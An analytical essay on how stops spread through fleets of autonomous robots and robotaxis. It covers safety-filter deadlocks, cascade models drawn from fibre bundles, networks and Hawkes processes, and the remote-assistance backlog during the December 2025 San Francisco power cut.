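Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, traces the problem to planners that predict each pedestrian's path separately, then seek a route that avoids all the predicted paths. These predictions become less certain further ahead. Suppose the standard deviation of a walker's predicted sideways position grows by 0.2 metres every second, and the robot must keep at least two standard deviations away. Two people walking 4 metres apart leave a usable gap of 3.2 metres one second ahead. Five seconds ahead, the robot must stay 2 metres from each person's predicted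 position, so there is no gap left.

Many researchers tried to solve this with more accurate predictions, which works in sparse crowds. Trautman showed that in dense crowds even perfect predictions of each person are not enough. If people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no gap, so the robot has to stop or go round, even when the people would let it through. The mistake is to treat the paths as fixed, when people make room for each other. In one cafeteria run, a robot trying to get out of people's way hit a wall.

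Trautman's solution is to predict everyone's path together, including the robot's. The model gives every combination of paths a probability:

P(all paths) ∝ ψ(all paths) × P(robot's path) × P(person 1's path) × P(person 2's path) × …

The separate predictions remain, but the new factor ψ is close to 0 for any combination of paths in which two walkers come too close at the same moment, and close to 1 otherwise. The robot finds a highly probable combination, takes a step along its own path in it, and recalculates.

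Suppose two people approach side by side, and the robot could pass between them if each moved over by 0.3 metres. If the standard deviation of their sideways movement is also 0.3 metres, a bell curve makes that shift 0.61 times as probable as walking straight on for one person, and 0.37 times for both. Going round them would take the robot 1.5 metres from its preferred line. If the standard deviation for the robot is 0.5 metres, that detour is only 0.011 times as probable as going straight. Passing between two people who step aside is therefore more than 30 times as probable as going round them, while ψ gives almost no probability to passing between two people who don't move. The robot therefore heads for the space between them before they have stepped aside.

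Trautman tested this in 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the most developed version, which also allows for several possible destinations per person, did about as well as humans steering the robot remotely. A state-of-the-art planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler planner that only reacted to nearby obstacles could not handle crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre. The results are strong for a real crowd, but they come from one hall, where overhead cameras tracked the diners.

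In *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020), a robot predicts where it might freeze or get in people's way and steers around that area. Combined with a learned collision-avoidance system, this method reduced freezing by more than 80 per cent in difficult scenarios. It relies less on people making room, but the robot needs somewhere else to go.

A robot that relies on others to make way can misjudge a nearby robot that has stopped. In a restaurant, for example, a model built to predict walking diners, who usually step aside, could keep predicting that a parked robot will move when it won't.

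### How two safe robots block each other

Robots can also stop each other without any prediction or uncertainty. Many robots have a *safety filter*, software that follows fixed rules and changes a movement command only when the command would break a safety condition. A common tool for this is the *control barrier function*, a quantity h that is positive when the robots are far enough apart, zero at the minimum distance and negative when they are too close. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2022) uses h = d² − D², where d is the distance between two robots and D is the minimum distance. The filters keep h from falling faster than γh per second, where γ is a constant the designers choose. The robots can therefore approach each other quickly from far away but must slow down as they get closer.

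Now put two warehouse robots in the narrow corridor, driving towards each other. Each planner requests 0.5 metres per second, the margin D is 1 metre, and γ is 1 per second. With the braking shared equally, each robot's speed limit is

γ(d² − D²) / 4d.

When the robots are 3 metres apart, the limit is 0.67 metres per second, so neither filter intervenes. At about 2.4 metres, the limit falls to 0.5 and both robots begin to slow down. It is 0.375 at 2 metres, about 0.05 at 1.1 metres, and zero at 1 metre. Five seconds after they begin to slow, the robots are 1.02 metres apart and moving at less than a centimetre per second. They have effectively stopped, and neither has reached its goal.

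This is a *deadlock*. In open space, the filters would still permit the robots to move sideways. But each filter selects the permitted velocity closest to the planned one, so when the plan is to go straight ahead and no forward speed is permitted, the filter selects zero.

Grover and colleagues proved that two such robots always end up deadlocked if their starting points and goals lie on one line and each has to get past the other. This is true even if one robot's planner pushes it towards its goal much harder than the other's does. Making robots less alike can prevent common-cause stops, but this kind of difference doesn't prevent a deadlock. Neither robot would have stopped if it had been alone in the building, so both stops are knock-on stops.

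In open space, two robots rarely deadlock because they would have to be exactly aligned. Grover and colleagues had to start their two-robot laboratory experiment from an assumed deadlock because sensor noise made that alignment so hard to achieve. But a narrow corridor forces robots into line. Three real robots deadlocked in the laboratory, and somebody had to separate them by hand. The number of possible deadlocked arrangements grows quickly with the number of robots, from 1 for two to 4 for three and 18 for four. For ten robots, the paper's lower bound works out at almost two million, though we can't tell from this how often robots would fall into any of them.

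One remedy is to give the robots a small random push. This gets them moving, but the same filters then apply again and may cause another deadlock, and the push itself can breach the safety margin. In Grover and colleagues' method, the robots detect a deadlock when they are almost still but have not reached their goals. They then circle each other at exactly the safety distance until they have swapped places, and drive on. The paper proves that two robots using this method reach their goals without deadlocking again, and demonstrates it with three. The paper does not cover larger groups, and robots cannot circle in a corridor too narrow for them to pass each other.

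*A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) presents a method for preventing deadlocks where several corridors cross. A central computer collects every robot's position and speed and sets all their accelerations. It uses a table of yielding preferences. If q₁₂ is smaller than q₂₁, robot 1 tends to slow down for robot 2 well before a collision threatens. The preferences do not fix an order of crossing, and in simulations the robots continued to coordinate when some of them failed.

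The proof covers any number of robots, but they must be identical and drive along straight corridors. They also all depend on the central computer. Rostomyan and colleagues warn that an earlier method, in which robots brake when they cannot satisfy their safety conditions, may cause deadlocks.

### When one stop triggers the next

The reasons for stopping that Kröger and Brettin collected include objects on the road, traffic jams and other road users breaking the rules. A car stopped in a live lane can create all three for the cars behind it.

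A stopped vehicle may block those behind it, as the two robots in the dark stretch of corridor blocked the five behind them. It also changes what the next car's cameras see. Training data probably contains few scenes of a driverless car standing in a live lane with its hazard lights on while traffic swerves round it, and fewer still with three such cars in a row. Each withdrawal can therefore make the scene less familiar to the next car, which may then stop even if it has room to pass. Developers could weaken this effect by training on such scenes, but they would have to anticipate that their own vehicles will be among the obstacles. After a power cut in San Francisco, Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and suggested that treating each vehicle as independent could make such gridlock hard to clear.

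Getting the vehicles moving again is harder still, because the rules that require a minimal risk condition contain little about how to end one. Kröger and Brettin cite an international standard under which resuming the trip always requires a human. That person has to work out why the car stopped, check that it is fit to drive, and decide whether to leave it there, return it to traffic or have it removed, possibly while looking after several other vehicles. Under EU rules, a fully automated vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause is gone. If the cause is another stopped vehicle, that vehicle has to move first, and it may be stuck behind a third.

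## Mathematical models of how stopping spreads

When a driverless car halts behind another halted car, the stopping may end there or spread through the whole fleet. Which happens depends on a few quantities that researchers have long studied in yarn, blackouts, epidemics and fashions. Nobody designed these models for AI agents, and nearly all the results come from mathematics or simulation. The models are more useful for deciding what to measure than for predicting the size of a particular cascade.

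### Agents that stop alike

Suppose each of 1,000 robots has a 1 per cent chance of withdrawing at any one check. If their detectors err independently, about 10 robots stop per check, with a standard deviation of about 3, and more than 20 stop in fewer than two checks out of a thousand. If the robots all share one detector, none stop at 99 per cent of checks and all 1,000 stop at the other 1 per cent. The average is 10 in both fleets, so a safety report that gave only the average would make them look the same.

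Most fleets lie somewhere between. For *N* agents that each withdraw with probability *p*, where ρ is the correlation between any two agents' withdrawals, the standard deviation of the number that stop is

√( N p (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] ).

Because ρ is multiplied by the size of the fleet, even a tiny correlation can have a large effect. Suppose each robot's chance of stopping is 0.5 per cent on most evenings but 10.5 per cent on one evening in twenty, when the light is poor. A fleet of 1,000 still averages 10 stops an evening, but it has about 5 on most evenings and about 105 on the bad ones. The correlation between any two robots is about 0.05, so an engineer who compared robots in pairs would find almost no relationship.

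*Algorithmic monoculture*, the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers, is named after fields planted with a single crop, which one disease can destroy. The usual worry is that everyone will fail together when conditions change, but Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can do harm even in ordinary conditions. In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate on its list. A firm can draw up its own list or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice instead of the best remaining candidate from an independent ranking. They proved that, under two fairly mild conditions, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the firms' own judgement and that both firms would choose, even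 though the two firms would hire better people if neither used it.

The same reasoning applies to withdrawal, although nobody withdraws in that model. If a second robot with the same software stops at the same dark stretch of corridor, it adds no information about whether the first was right to stop.

The harm from monoculture may be modest in ordinary conditions. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in another hiring model and concludes that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk to the overall welfare". But that result concerns how well a market matches people to jobs, so it gives little reason to expect modest harm when a shared detector is used in conditions outside its training.

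Buying models from different suppliers should help, but perhaps less than buyers expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared real language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. On another leaderboard, of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The variety among models could therefore shrink as they improve.

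Voting doesn't restore lost variety among models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent.

These figures measure how often models make the same mistakes, not how often they stop together. Models that are all confidently wrong would all continue. Models that make the same mistakes probably also treat the same inputs as unfamiliar, but neither study tested this. The closest evidence comes from a simulated job market. Kim and colleagues had language models rank real résumés for up to 20 firms, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. If the rankings had been unrelated, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would have been rejected by all 20 firms. With a randomly chosen model at each firm, about 20 per cent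 were. If the same pattern holds for tasks, passing a declined task to a different model will often produce a second refusal.

### Agents that take over each other's work

Correlated agents can all stop without affecting one another. The simplest model in which one failure can cause others comes from textile research. In 1926 Frederick Thomas Peirce described a bundle of fibres that hang side by side and share a weight. When one fibre snaps, the others carry more of the weight, and some of them may snap too. *Models and Measures of Statistical Physics and Sociophysics for Fracture Mechanics* (Sarkar, Biswas and Chakrabarti, 2026) derives the bundle's behaviour when all the surviving fibres share the load equally.

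For fibres, read robots. Each robot has a capacity, the most work it can take on before it withdraws, and capacities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The total work amounts to *s* for each robot in the original fleet. If a fraction *U* of the fleet is still working, each working robot carries s/U. Every robot with a capacity below s/U stops, and because capacities are evenly spread, those robots make up a fraction s/U of the original fleet. The cascade therefore settles when

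U = 1 − s/U.

Multiplying by *U* gives U² − U + s = 0, and the solution that the fleet actually reaches is

U = ½ + √(¼ − s).

Suppose 1,000 robots share 240 units of work equally, so each robot's share is s = 0.24. The 240 weakest robots stop at once. The other 760 now carry 0.316 each, which stops another 76, and the next round stops 35 more. Stopping continues until 600 robots are left working. Of the 400 that stopped, 160 could have handled their original share, so theirs are knock-on stops.

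Half the fleet survives at s = 0.25, but no robots survive at higher values. Because the robots share the work equally, a group can carry only its size multiplied by the capacity of its weakest member. The strongest 600 robots include one with a capacity of only 0.4, so they can carry 600 × 0.4 = 240 units. The strongest 500 can carry 500 × 0.5 = 250, and the strongest 400 can carry 400 × 0.6 = 240. No number of survivors can carry more than 250 units, so if the work exceeds that, robots keep stopping until none are left.

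The collapse can slow down before it speeds up again, so an operator might reasonably conclude partway through that the worst was over. With 260 units of work, 260 robots stop in the first round and 91 in the second, and the number keeps falling until only about 20 stop per round, with half the fleet still running. The number stopping per round then rises again, and by the fourteenth round every robot has stopped. Cancelling 5 per cent of the work at the halfway point would have kept the remaining half running. Five rounds later, the operator would have to cancel about 13 per cent to keep a third running.

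The limit depends on how capacities vary. Sarkar and colleagues also solve the model for fleets in which most members are strong or most are weak. Identical robots all cope until the load reaches their common capacity, so no formula is needed for them.

| Capacities | Average capacity | Highest load per original robot | Share still working at that load |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
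| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Mostly strong | 0.67 | 0.38 | 67% |
| Mostly weak | 0.33 | 0.15 | 44% |

The advice to make agents less alike has a drawback. Identical robots can carry twice as much as a varied fleet with the same average capacity, because the varied fleet's weak members drop out early and pass their work on. But identical robots give no warning before they stop. In the fleet with evenly spread capacities, one extra unit of work stops about 5 robots at a load of 240, about 13 at 248 and about 32 at 249, so an operator who keeps records could notice that the fleet is close to its limit.

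*Optimizing the robustness of electrical power systems against cascading failures* (2016) proves that, when load is shared equally, the final breakdown is always a sudden jump, whatever the mix of loads and capacities. The mix determines only whether failures speed up beforehand. In *The equal load-sharing model of cascade failures in power grids*, Scala and De Sanctis Lucentini (2015) argue that the model roughly fits electricity networks, a form of ordinary automation, because power from a disconnected line spreads over the whole grid and can overload distant lines. When they varied the starting loads at random, the model grid broke down within a band of average loads instead of at one exact value. The band narrowed roughly with the square root of the number of lines, so a grid with 100 times as many lines would have a band a tenth as wide. Larger systems therefore break down more predictably,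 on average, and more abruptly.

Scala and De Sanctis Lucentini also point out two ways in which the model is too pessimistic. It keeps the total load constant, while a real blackout cuts off customers and so reduces demand. It also leaves out the possibility that the network splits into islands, some of which keep running. The load on a robot fleet similarly falls if people cancel orders or carry the goods themselves.

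### Agents that respond to their neighbours

Under equal sharing, every agent is connected to every other, but in traffic a car responds mainly to the vehicles it can see. Watts (2002) studied this kind of local influence in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*. Watts mostly had in mind people adopting a product or an opinion, but the mathematics applies equally well if "adopting" means stopping.

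Each agent has *k* neighbours and a threshold φ. It stops if at least a fraction φ of its neighbours have stopped, and it never restarts. At the beginning, only one agent or a very small share of agents has stopped. In a large, sparse network, hardly any agent will have two neighbours in that first group, so the cascade can only start through agents that stop when a single neighbour does. Watts calls these agents, for which φ ≤ 1/k, *vulnerable*. With a threshold of 0.18, a robot with five neighbours is vulnerable because each one makes up 20 per cent of its neighbours, but a robot with six is not, because each one makes up less than 17 per cent.

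A single stop can set off a cascade through a large part of the network if

Σ k(k − 1) ρₖ pₖ > z,

where pₖ is the share of agents with *k* neighbours, ρₖ is the chance that such an agent is vulnerable (not the correlation above), and *z* is the average number of neighbours. The formula comes from following one link away from a stopped agent. Links lead more often to well-connected agents, so the chance of arriving at one with *k* neighbours is k pₖ/z. If that agent is vulnerable, it stops, and can pass the stop along its other k − 1 links. Adding up these possibilities gives the average number of onward links, and the condition is that this average exceeds 1. If every robot has exactly four neighbours and a threshold of 0.18, every robot is vulnerable and each link leads to three more, so one stop spreads. With exactly six neighbours each, a single stop spreads to nobody.

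Adding connections can therefore either help or hinder a cascade. With fewer than about one neighbour per agent, the network is split into fragments, and a cascade cannot spread beyond the fragment where it starts. When agents have many neighbours, one stopped neighbour is too small a fraction of what each agent sees to make it stop too. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) gives the rule of thumb that large cascades are possible only if the threshold is below 1 divided by the average number of neighbours. For a threshold of 0.18, that means fewer than about 5.6 neighbours, and the limit in Watts's simulations was near 6. By contrast, extra contacts only help a disease to spread.

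An operator is most easily misled when the network is just inside the upper limit. Watts ran 1,000 trials there on a network of 1,000 agents. In almost all of them, the first stop died out within a few steps, but in one it spread to the whole network. Nothing about that first stop distinguished it from the others. A fleet in this state could go through hundreds of minor incidents without a widespread stop, giving its operator seemingly strong evidence that stops do not spread.

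Variety among agents can again make cascades more or less likely. When Watts gave agents different thresholds around the same average, cascades occurred in a wider range of networks, because the most sensitive agents could start them. When he instead varied the number of neighbours widely, a stop at a randomly chosen agent was less likely to spread, but a stop at one of the best-connected agents was far more likely than average to start a cascade.

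A threshold expressed as a fraction suits agents that treat a neighbour's stop as evidence, such as cars that become more cautious as more of the vehicles around them stand still. It doesn't suit physical blocking, because a single stopped robot in a single-file corridor stops the robot behind it, no matter how many others that robot can see moving.

### How many stops each stop causes

The condition in Watts's model is a special case of a simpler idea. Let *R*, the *branching ratio*, be the average number of further stops that each stop directly causes. One initial stop leads to *R* stops on average, those lead to R² more, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the expected total is

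1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R).

Let *R* be the average number of further stops that each stop directly causes. When *R* is 0.5, one initial stop leads to an average of 2 stops in total, including itself. The total is 5 when *R* is 0.8 and 20 when *R* is 0.95. Raising *R* from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total from 10 to 20. Slightly shorter gaps between vehicles could raise *R* by that much, as could longer waits for an overloaded remote helper.

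The total number of stops varies widely around the average. If the number of direct follow-on stops follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for rare and roughly independent events, then at R = 0.8 about 45 per cent of initial stops cause no others. The standard deviation of the total is 10, twice the average. At R = 1.1, about 82 per cent of cascades still die out by chance, while the rest grow until too few agents remain to sustain them. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) describes the same change in simple failure models. Up to a ratio of 1, cascades come in all sizes, with large ones increasingly rare, while above 1 they are either small or huge.

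*Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes* (Qi, Ju and Sun, 2014) applies this to simulated blackouts on a standard test network with 118 connection points. The simulation produces outages in rounds, and *R* is estimated by dividing the number of outages after the first round by the total number. For example, 100 initial stops followed by 400 more give 400/500 = 0.8, which agrees with the formula's total of 5 stops per initial stop.

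They also found that the network was closer to the critical point when they included the effects of different kinds of outage on one another. Suppose each stopped robot causes an average of 0.5 further robot stops and 0.4 conveyor stops, and each stopped conveyor causes 0.5 further conveyor stops and 0.4 robot stops. An engineer who studied only the effect of robots on robots would expect 2 stops in all. Each stop actually causes 0.9 others across both kinds of machine, so the expected total is 10. Two companies with robotaxis on the same street could easily make the same mistake if each studied only its own cars.

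### Using timing to find the cause

The timing of stops, unlike their number, can help show whether they had a shared outside cause or triggered one another. Stops with a shared cause tend to happen close together. In a corridor, a stop triggered by an earlier one follows it after roughly the time the next robot takes to arrive.

Seismologists separate earthquakes from aftershocks with a model called a *Hawkes process*, which other researchers have applied to epidemics and trading. In the version that Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, analyses, the rate of new events at time *t* is

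λ(t) = μ + Σ R β e^(−β(t − tᵢ)).

Here μ is the rate of events with outside causes, and the sum runs over all earlier events, at times tᵢ. Each earlier event adds *R* later events on average, with an average delay of 1/β. The chance that a given event had an outside cause is μ divided by the total rate when it occurred.

Suppose outside causes stop one robot every 10 minutes on average (μ = 0.1 per minute), *R* is 0.8, and the average delay is 2 minutes. If a robot stops 1 minute after a lone earlier stop, the earlier stop adds 0.24 per minute to the outside rate of 0.1, so the chance that an outside cause stopped the robot is about 29 per cent. If it stops 10 minutes after, the chance is about 97 per cent. Over a long period, the overall rate settles at μ/(1 − *R*), or one stop every 2 minutes. *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013)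 notes that, if outside causes occur at a steady rate and *R* is below 1, *R* also equals the share of events that other events caused, which here would be four stops in five.

Outside causes rarely keep to a steady rate, so a storm that stops robots one after another over ten minutes can look like a chain reaction. Sornette's method fits both explanations, a surge in μ and a temporary rise in *R*, and uses the data to choose between them. In simulations, it misclassified a pure surge as a chain reaction less than 1 per cent of the time, but errors were more likely when the analyst assumed the wrong delay. Fleet operators can estimate this delay by measuring how long a following robot takes to reach a stopped one. They may also have logs that record whether each robot stopped because of a high uncertainty score or a blocked path.

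Sornette also warns against fitting a single value of *R* to a whole record. In simulated data where *R* was normally 0.65 but rose to 1.35 for a while, the usual fit gave about 0.96. An analyst would have concluded that the system was always close to losing control, when it was usually quite stable and briefly out of control. The remedies differ because a permanently high *R* is a design fault, while a short rise calls for finding out what changed.

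In the 2015 MERS outbreak in South Korea, Sornette's method showed that transmission by hospital patients had collapsed by 28 May, before new cases peaked. The peak was a delayed effect of earlier infections. Similarly, the number of stopped vehicles in a fleet could keep rising after the operator had fixed the cause.

### Withdrawal that stops a cascade

Motter (2004), in *Cascade control and defense in complex networks*, found a case in which a withdrawal helps, whereas in all the models above it does harm or has no effect. In the simulation, every pair of nodes in a network exchanges one packet per time step along the shortest route. A node's load is the number of packets that pass through it, and its capacity is its starting load times a safety factor. When a node drops out, packets take other routes, and any node whose load exceeds its capacity fails too.

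Motter removed the busiest 0.1 per cent of nodes from a network of 5,000, in which each node could carry 50 per cent more than its starting load. The resulting cascade left only about 6 per cent of the nodes connected in one piece. When Motter repeated the attack but also switched off a well-chosen share of the least central nodes before the overloads could spread, about 60 per cent stayed connected.

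Switching off nodes at the edge of a network limits a cascade because these nodes create more traffic than they carry for others. Removing them lightens the load on the centre and hardly breaks up the rest of the network. If the operator removes too few, the cascade continues, and beyond about 40 per cent the removals themselves cause nearly all of the damage. Cutting overloaded links instead of nodes also helped, leaving about six times as many nodes connected as no defence.

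Whether a withdrawal protects the other agents depends on whether it removes load or passes it to them. A robot that stops in a side bay and cancels its own low-priority trips frees space in the corridor. If it hands those trips to the rest of the fleet, it adds to their load, as in the fibre model. Motter's defence requires someone who knows which nodes are central and can act between the first failure and the next. Agents that withdraw because they are uncertain do not choose the time or place this way, because their uncertainty scores contain no information about which nodes are central or when failures occur.

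### Where the assumptions fail for adaptive agents

Unlike fibres, which have fixed strengths and stay broken, AI agents can restart, find new routes, and change their thresholds in response to what happens. Fazli, Khanjanianpak and Azimi-Tafreshi (2024), in *Control of cascading failures using protective measures*, simulated a version of Watts's model in which 3,000 agents can accept a penalty to raise their thresholds, copying neighbours when that seems advantageous. Failed agents can also recover. When protection was weak, a large cascade persisted, and for some settings the share of protected agents rose and fell repeatedly, because agents dropped their protection when its benefit no longer seemed to justify the penalty. When protection was strong, the cascade died out. At intermediate strengths, the same settings could lead to either outcome. A high enough chance of recovery also ended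 cascades, which suggests that how quickly stopped agents can return to work deserves as much attention as how often they stop.

The branching ratio assumes that the effects of separate stops simply add up. When they don't, *Effective Measure of Endogeneity for the Autoregressive Conditional Duration Point Processes* (2013) notes, the division into parent and child events is not valid. For example, a car that can steer round one stopped vehicle but not three in a row has no fixed *R*. Models that proceed in rounds assume that the system settles before the next failure, but *Cascading Failures as Continuous Phase-Space Transitions* (2017) shows for power grids that disturbances between rounds can make the real cascade larger, and that the order in which faults occur can change the result.

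The most serious gap in the standard models is that they leave out how a stop changes what other agents perceive. In these models, a stop changes another agent's load or its count of stopped neighbours, but not its judgement. If an agent withdraws when conditions look unfamiliar, other agents' stops can affect that judgement, because the stopped agents are part of the conditions it sees. Hammond and colleagues list this kind of shift in conditions, along with feedback loops and sudden changes of state, among the ways groups of adaptive AI systems can become unstable.

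In the fleet of 1,000 robots with a threshold of 0.7, scores on an ordinary evening average 0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and about 11 robots stop. Suppose that seeing stopped robots raises each robot's score by 0.05 for every tenth of the fleet that has stopped. The number of stops on an ordinary evening then rises only from 11 to about 13, and an engineer would estimate an *R* of about 0.16 from those figures.

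Then the company fits the dimmer lamps, which raise the average score to 0.57. Without the feedback, about 97 robots would stop. With an *R* of 0.16, the engineer would expect about 115. But the 97 stopped robots raise the other robots' scores enough to bring the total to 207. The following rounds bring it to 396, 752 and 993, until practically the whole fleet has stopped. Each stopped robot affects the scores just as much as before, but the new lamps have moved many more robots close to the threshold.

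Developers could not have found this loop in records of ordinary evenings. To find such a loop in advance, they have to test how their agents behave when a large part of the fleet has already stopped.

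## Robotaxi stoppages and the overload of remote helpers

Robotaxis, which carry paying passengers without a driver, are the clearest real example of many AI agents stopping at once, because they run on learned software, hundreds of them share the same streets, and passers-by film them when they stall. The first incidents were small. In June 2022, a group of cars from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, stopped together at a San Francisco junction and blocked it for hours. About ten more stalled in the city's North Beach district in August 2023, which Cruise blamed on music festival crowds overloading the mobile network. Fortune reports that city officials had flagged dozens of standstills before California approved commercial robotaxi service that month. Cruise lost its permit later in 2023 for a different reason, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

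### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a much larger stoppage hit Waymo, the robotaxi company of Google's parent, Alphabet. A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. Sometimes, though, a car first sends a request for confirmation to *remote assistance*, people who answer automated vehicles' questions from a distance. That evening, the cars stood still until they received a reply.

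In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, posted three days later, Waymo reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sent so many requests for remote help at once that a backlog built up, and the late replies added to the congestion. Some cars stopped at the edge of a junction with their hazard lights flashing, and others stopped in the middle. One resident told Fortune that five of them had crowded a nearby junction. Waymo eventually paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in batches. It resumed service on Sunday afternoon.

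Accounts of the size of the stoppage differ, partly because some confuse stops with cars. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reported for the local television station ABC7 that city officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more. A car that waited that long at four dark junctions would count four times. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a summary by the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which can't be right if Fortune is correct that Waymo had only hundreds of cars in the city.

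KQED reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's phone line for emergency crews. According to the SFCTA, at least three cars got in the way of emergency crews, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which was the substation fire. A stopped car could in principle have prolonged the outage that had caused it to stop, though nobody has shown that this happened.

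Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks had to collect 62 cars, and the SFCTA counts at least 63 retrievals. Emergency crews moved two cars.

### How a queue for help strands a fleet

Waymo told city supervisors in March 2026 that it had about 70 helpers for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars in a blacked-out city, also with 70 helpers, illustrates how a team of that size can fall behind. Each moving car requests help once every five minutes on average, or 0.2 times a minute, then stands still until a helper answers.

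If an answer takes 30 seconds, 70 helpers can give 140 answers a minute. A thousand moving cars would send 200 requests a minute, so a queue forms. As with the warehouse robots, it stops growing once the cars still moving send only as many requests as the helpers can answer:

moving cars = helpers / (requests per car per minute × minutes per answer) = 70 / (0.2 × 0.5) = 700.

The other 300 stand still. If an answer takes 60 seconds, only 350 can keep moving and 650 stand still. The table compares this with a fleet where every car has its own helper.

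| Time per answer | Cars standing still, one helper each | Cars standing still, 70 helpers | Average stop, 70 helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 63 | 63 | 0.3 minutes |
| 30 seconds | 91 | 300 | 2.1 minutes |
| 45 seconds | 130 | 533 | 5.7 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 167 | 650 | 9.3 minutes |

When each answer takes 20 seconds, the helpers can just about keep up. At 30 seconds, nearly five times as many cars are left standing, because the team has gone from slightly too large to slightly too small. With 60-second answers, more than 400 cars would be standing five minutes after the lights failed and about 620 after fifteen, so extra staff called in from home would arrive too late to prevent the queue.

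If each answer takes 30 seconds, increasing the number of helpers from 70 to 100 would cut the number of standing cars from 300 to a little over 90. Halving the number of questions instead would let the original 70 helpers keep up, and only about 48 cars would be standing at any moment.

Another option is to take some cars out of service before they get stuck. Suppose the operator parks 300 of the 1,000 cars off the street as soon as the lights fail. The other 700 send few enough requests for the helpers to cope, so about 64 are stopped and 636 are moving. The overloaded fleet had 700 cars moving, so this one can carry only slightly fewer passengers, and it leaves far fewer cars stopped in the road. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. He called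 the event an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. The arithmetic supports his advice, provided that the cars can park without remote help.

### How far the published figures explain the backlog

Nobody outside Waymo can repeat this calculation with real numbers, because the company has not published how many cars were out that evening, how often they requested help, how long responses took or how many helpers were working. In January 2026 California's utilities regulator, which issues robotaxi permits, asked for the number of stalled vehicles and a timeline. Waymo declined to provide either, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. In March it also declined to tell city supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, the SFCTA reports.

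The figure of 70 is ambiguous. KQED reports that Waymo employs 70 remote operators, while CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that about 70 are on duty at any given time. If 70 were the whole staff and each worked a 40-hour week, only about 17 would be on duty at once, on average. According to the SFCTA's summary, Waymo would not disclose the ratio of helpers to cars. Both numbers date from March, and the fleet was smaller in December, when it had a little over 2,500 cars.

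If 70 remote helpers were on duty and each took 30 seconds to answer a request, each of 3,000 cars could ask for help only about once every 21 minutes. A team of that size is large enough only while most cars go long stretches without needing help. A car driving through a blacked-out district may meet several dark traffic signals within 21 minutes.

The published figures make a shortage of helpers plausible but don't prove it. If each of the 7,000 successful crossings had begun with a 30-second request, the total would be about 58 hours of work, which 70 helpers could finish in 50 minutes. They could have managed that if the requests had been spread evenly over an evening. If there was a shortage, then requests came in bunches, answers took much longer than 30 seconds, fewer helpers were available, or cars that never got across sent repeated requests. Waymo's description of a "concentrated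 spike" suggests bunching, but the other factors could also have contributed.

The number of long stops also puts a rough limit on how bad the overload was. In the hypothetical fleet where each answer takes 60 seconds, nearly every stop lasts more than two minutes, and the fleet would reach 1,600 such stops in about 23 minutes. The real overload must have been milder, patchier or much shorter.

### What the power cut caused and what the queue added

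The power cut was a common cause because it put dark junctions in front of every car in the affected districts. It is less clear that the conditions were unfamiliar, since Waymo had prepared its cars for dark signals and they crossed thousands of them. The scale was new, with a third of the city going dark at once. Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it first deployed its cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. Many of the checks were probably false alarms, since Waymo's remedy was to let the cars cross more often without asking. A false alarm does little harm while helpers are idle, so a company could easily leave a cautious threshold in place as its fleet grows, until an event like this one overloads the helpers.

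If a remote helper had been available for every car, a check might have paused it for half a minute, but the backlog turned such pauses into stops long enough to block a junction. Waymo told the city that the same surge of requests had also slowed its answers to outside callers on the emergency line. Some of the stopped cars blocked other robotaxis, which then had to stop too. Wang describes a separate video of a much smaller case, in which two Waymos on a residential street seem to have hit each other and a third seems to have stopped because it sensed them.

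Waymo has published nothing that would let readers estimate how many long stops the same cars would have made with enough helpers, so the queue's share of the total is unknown.

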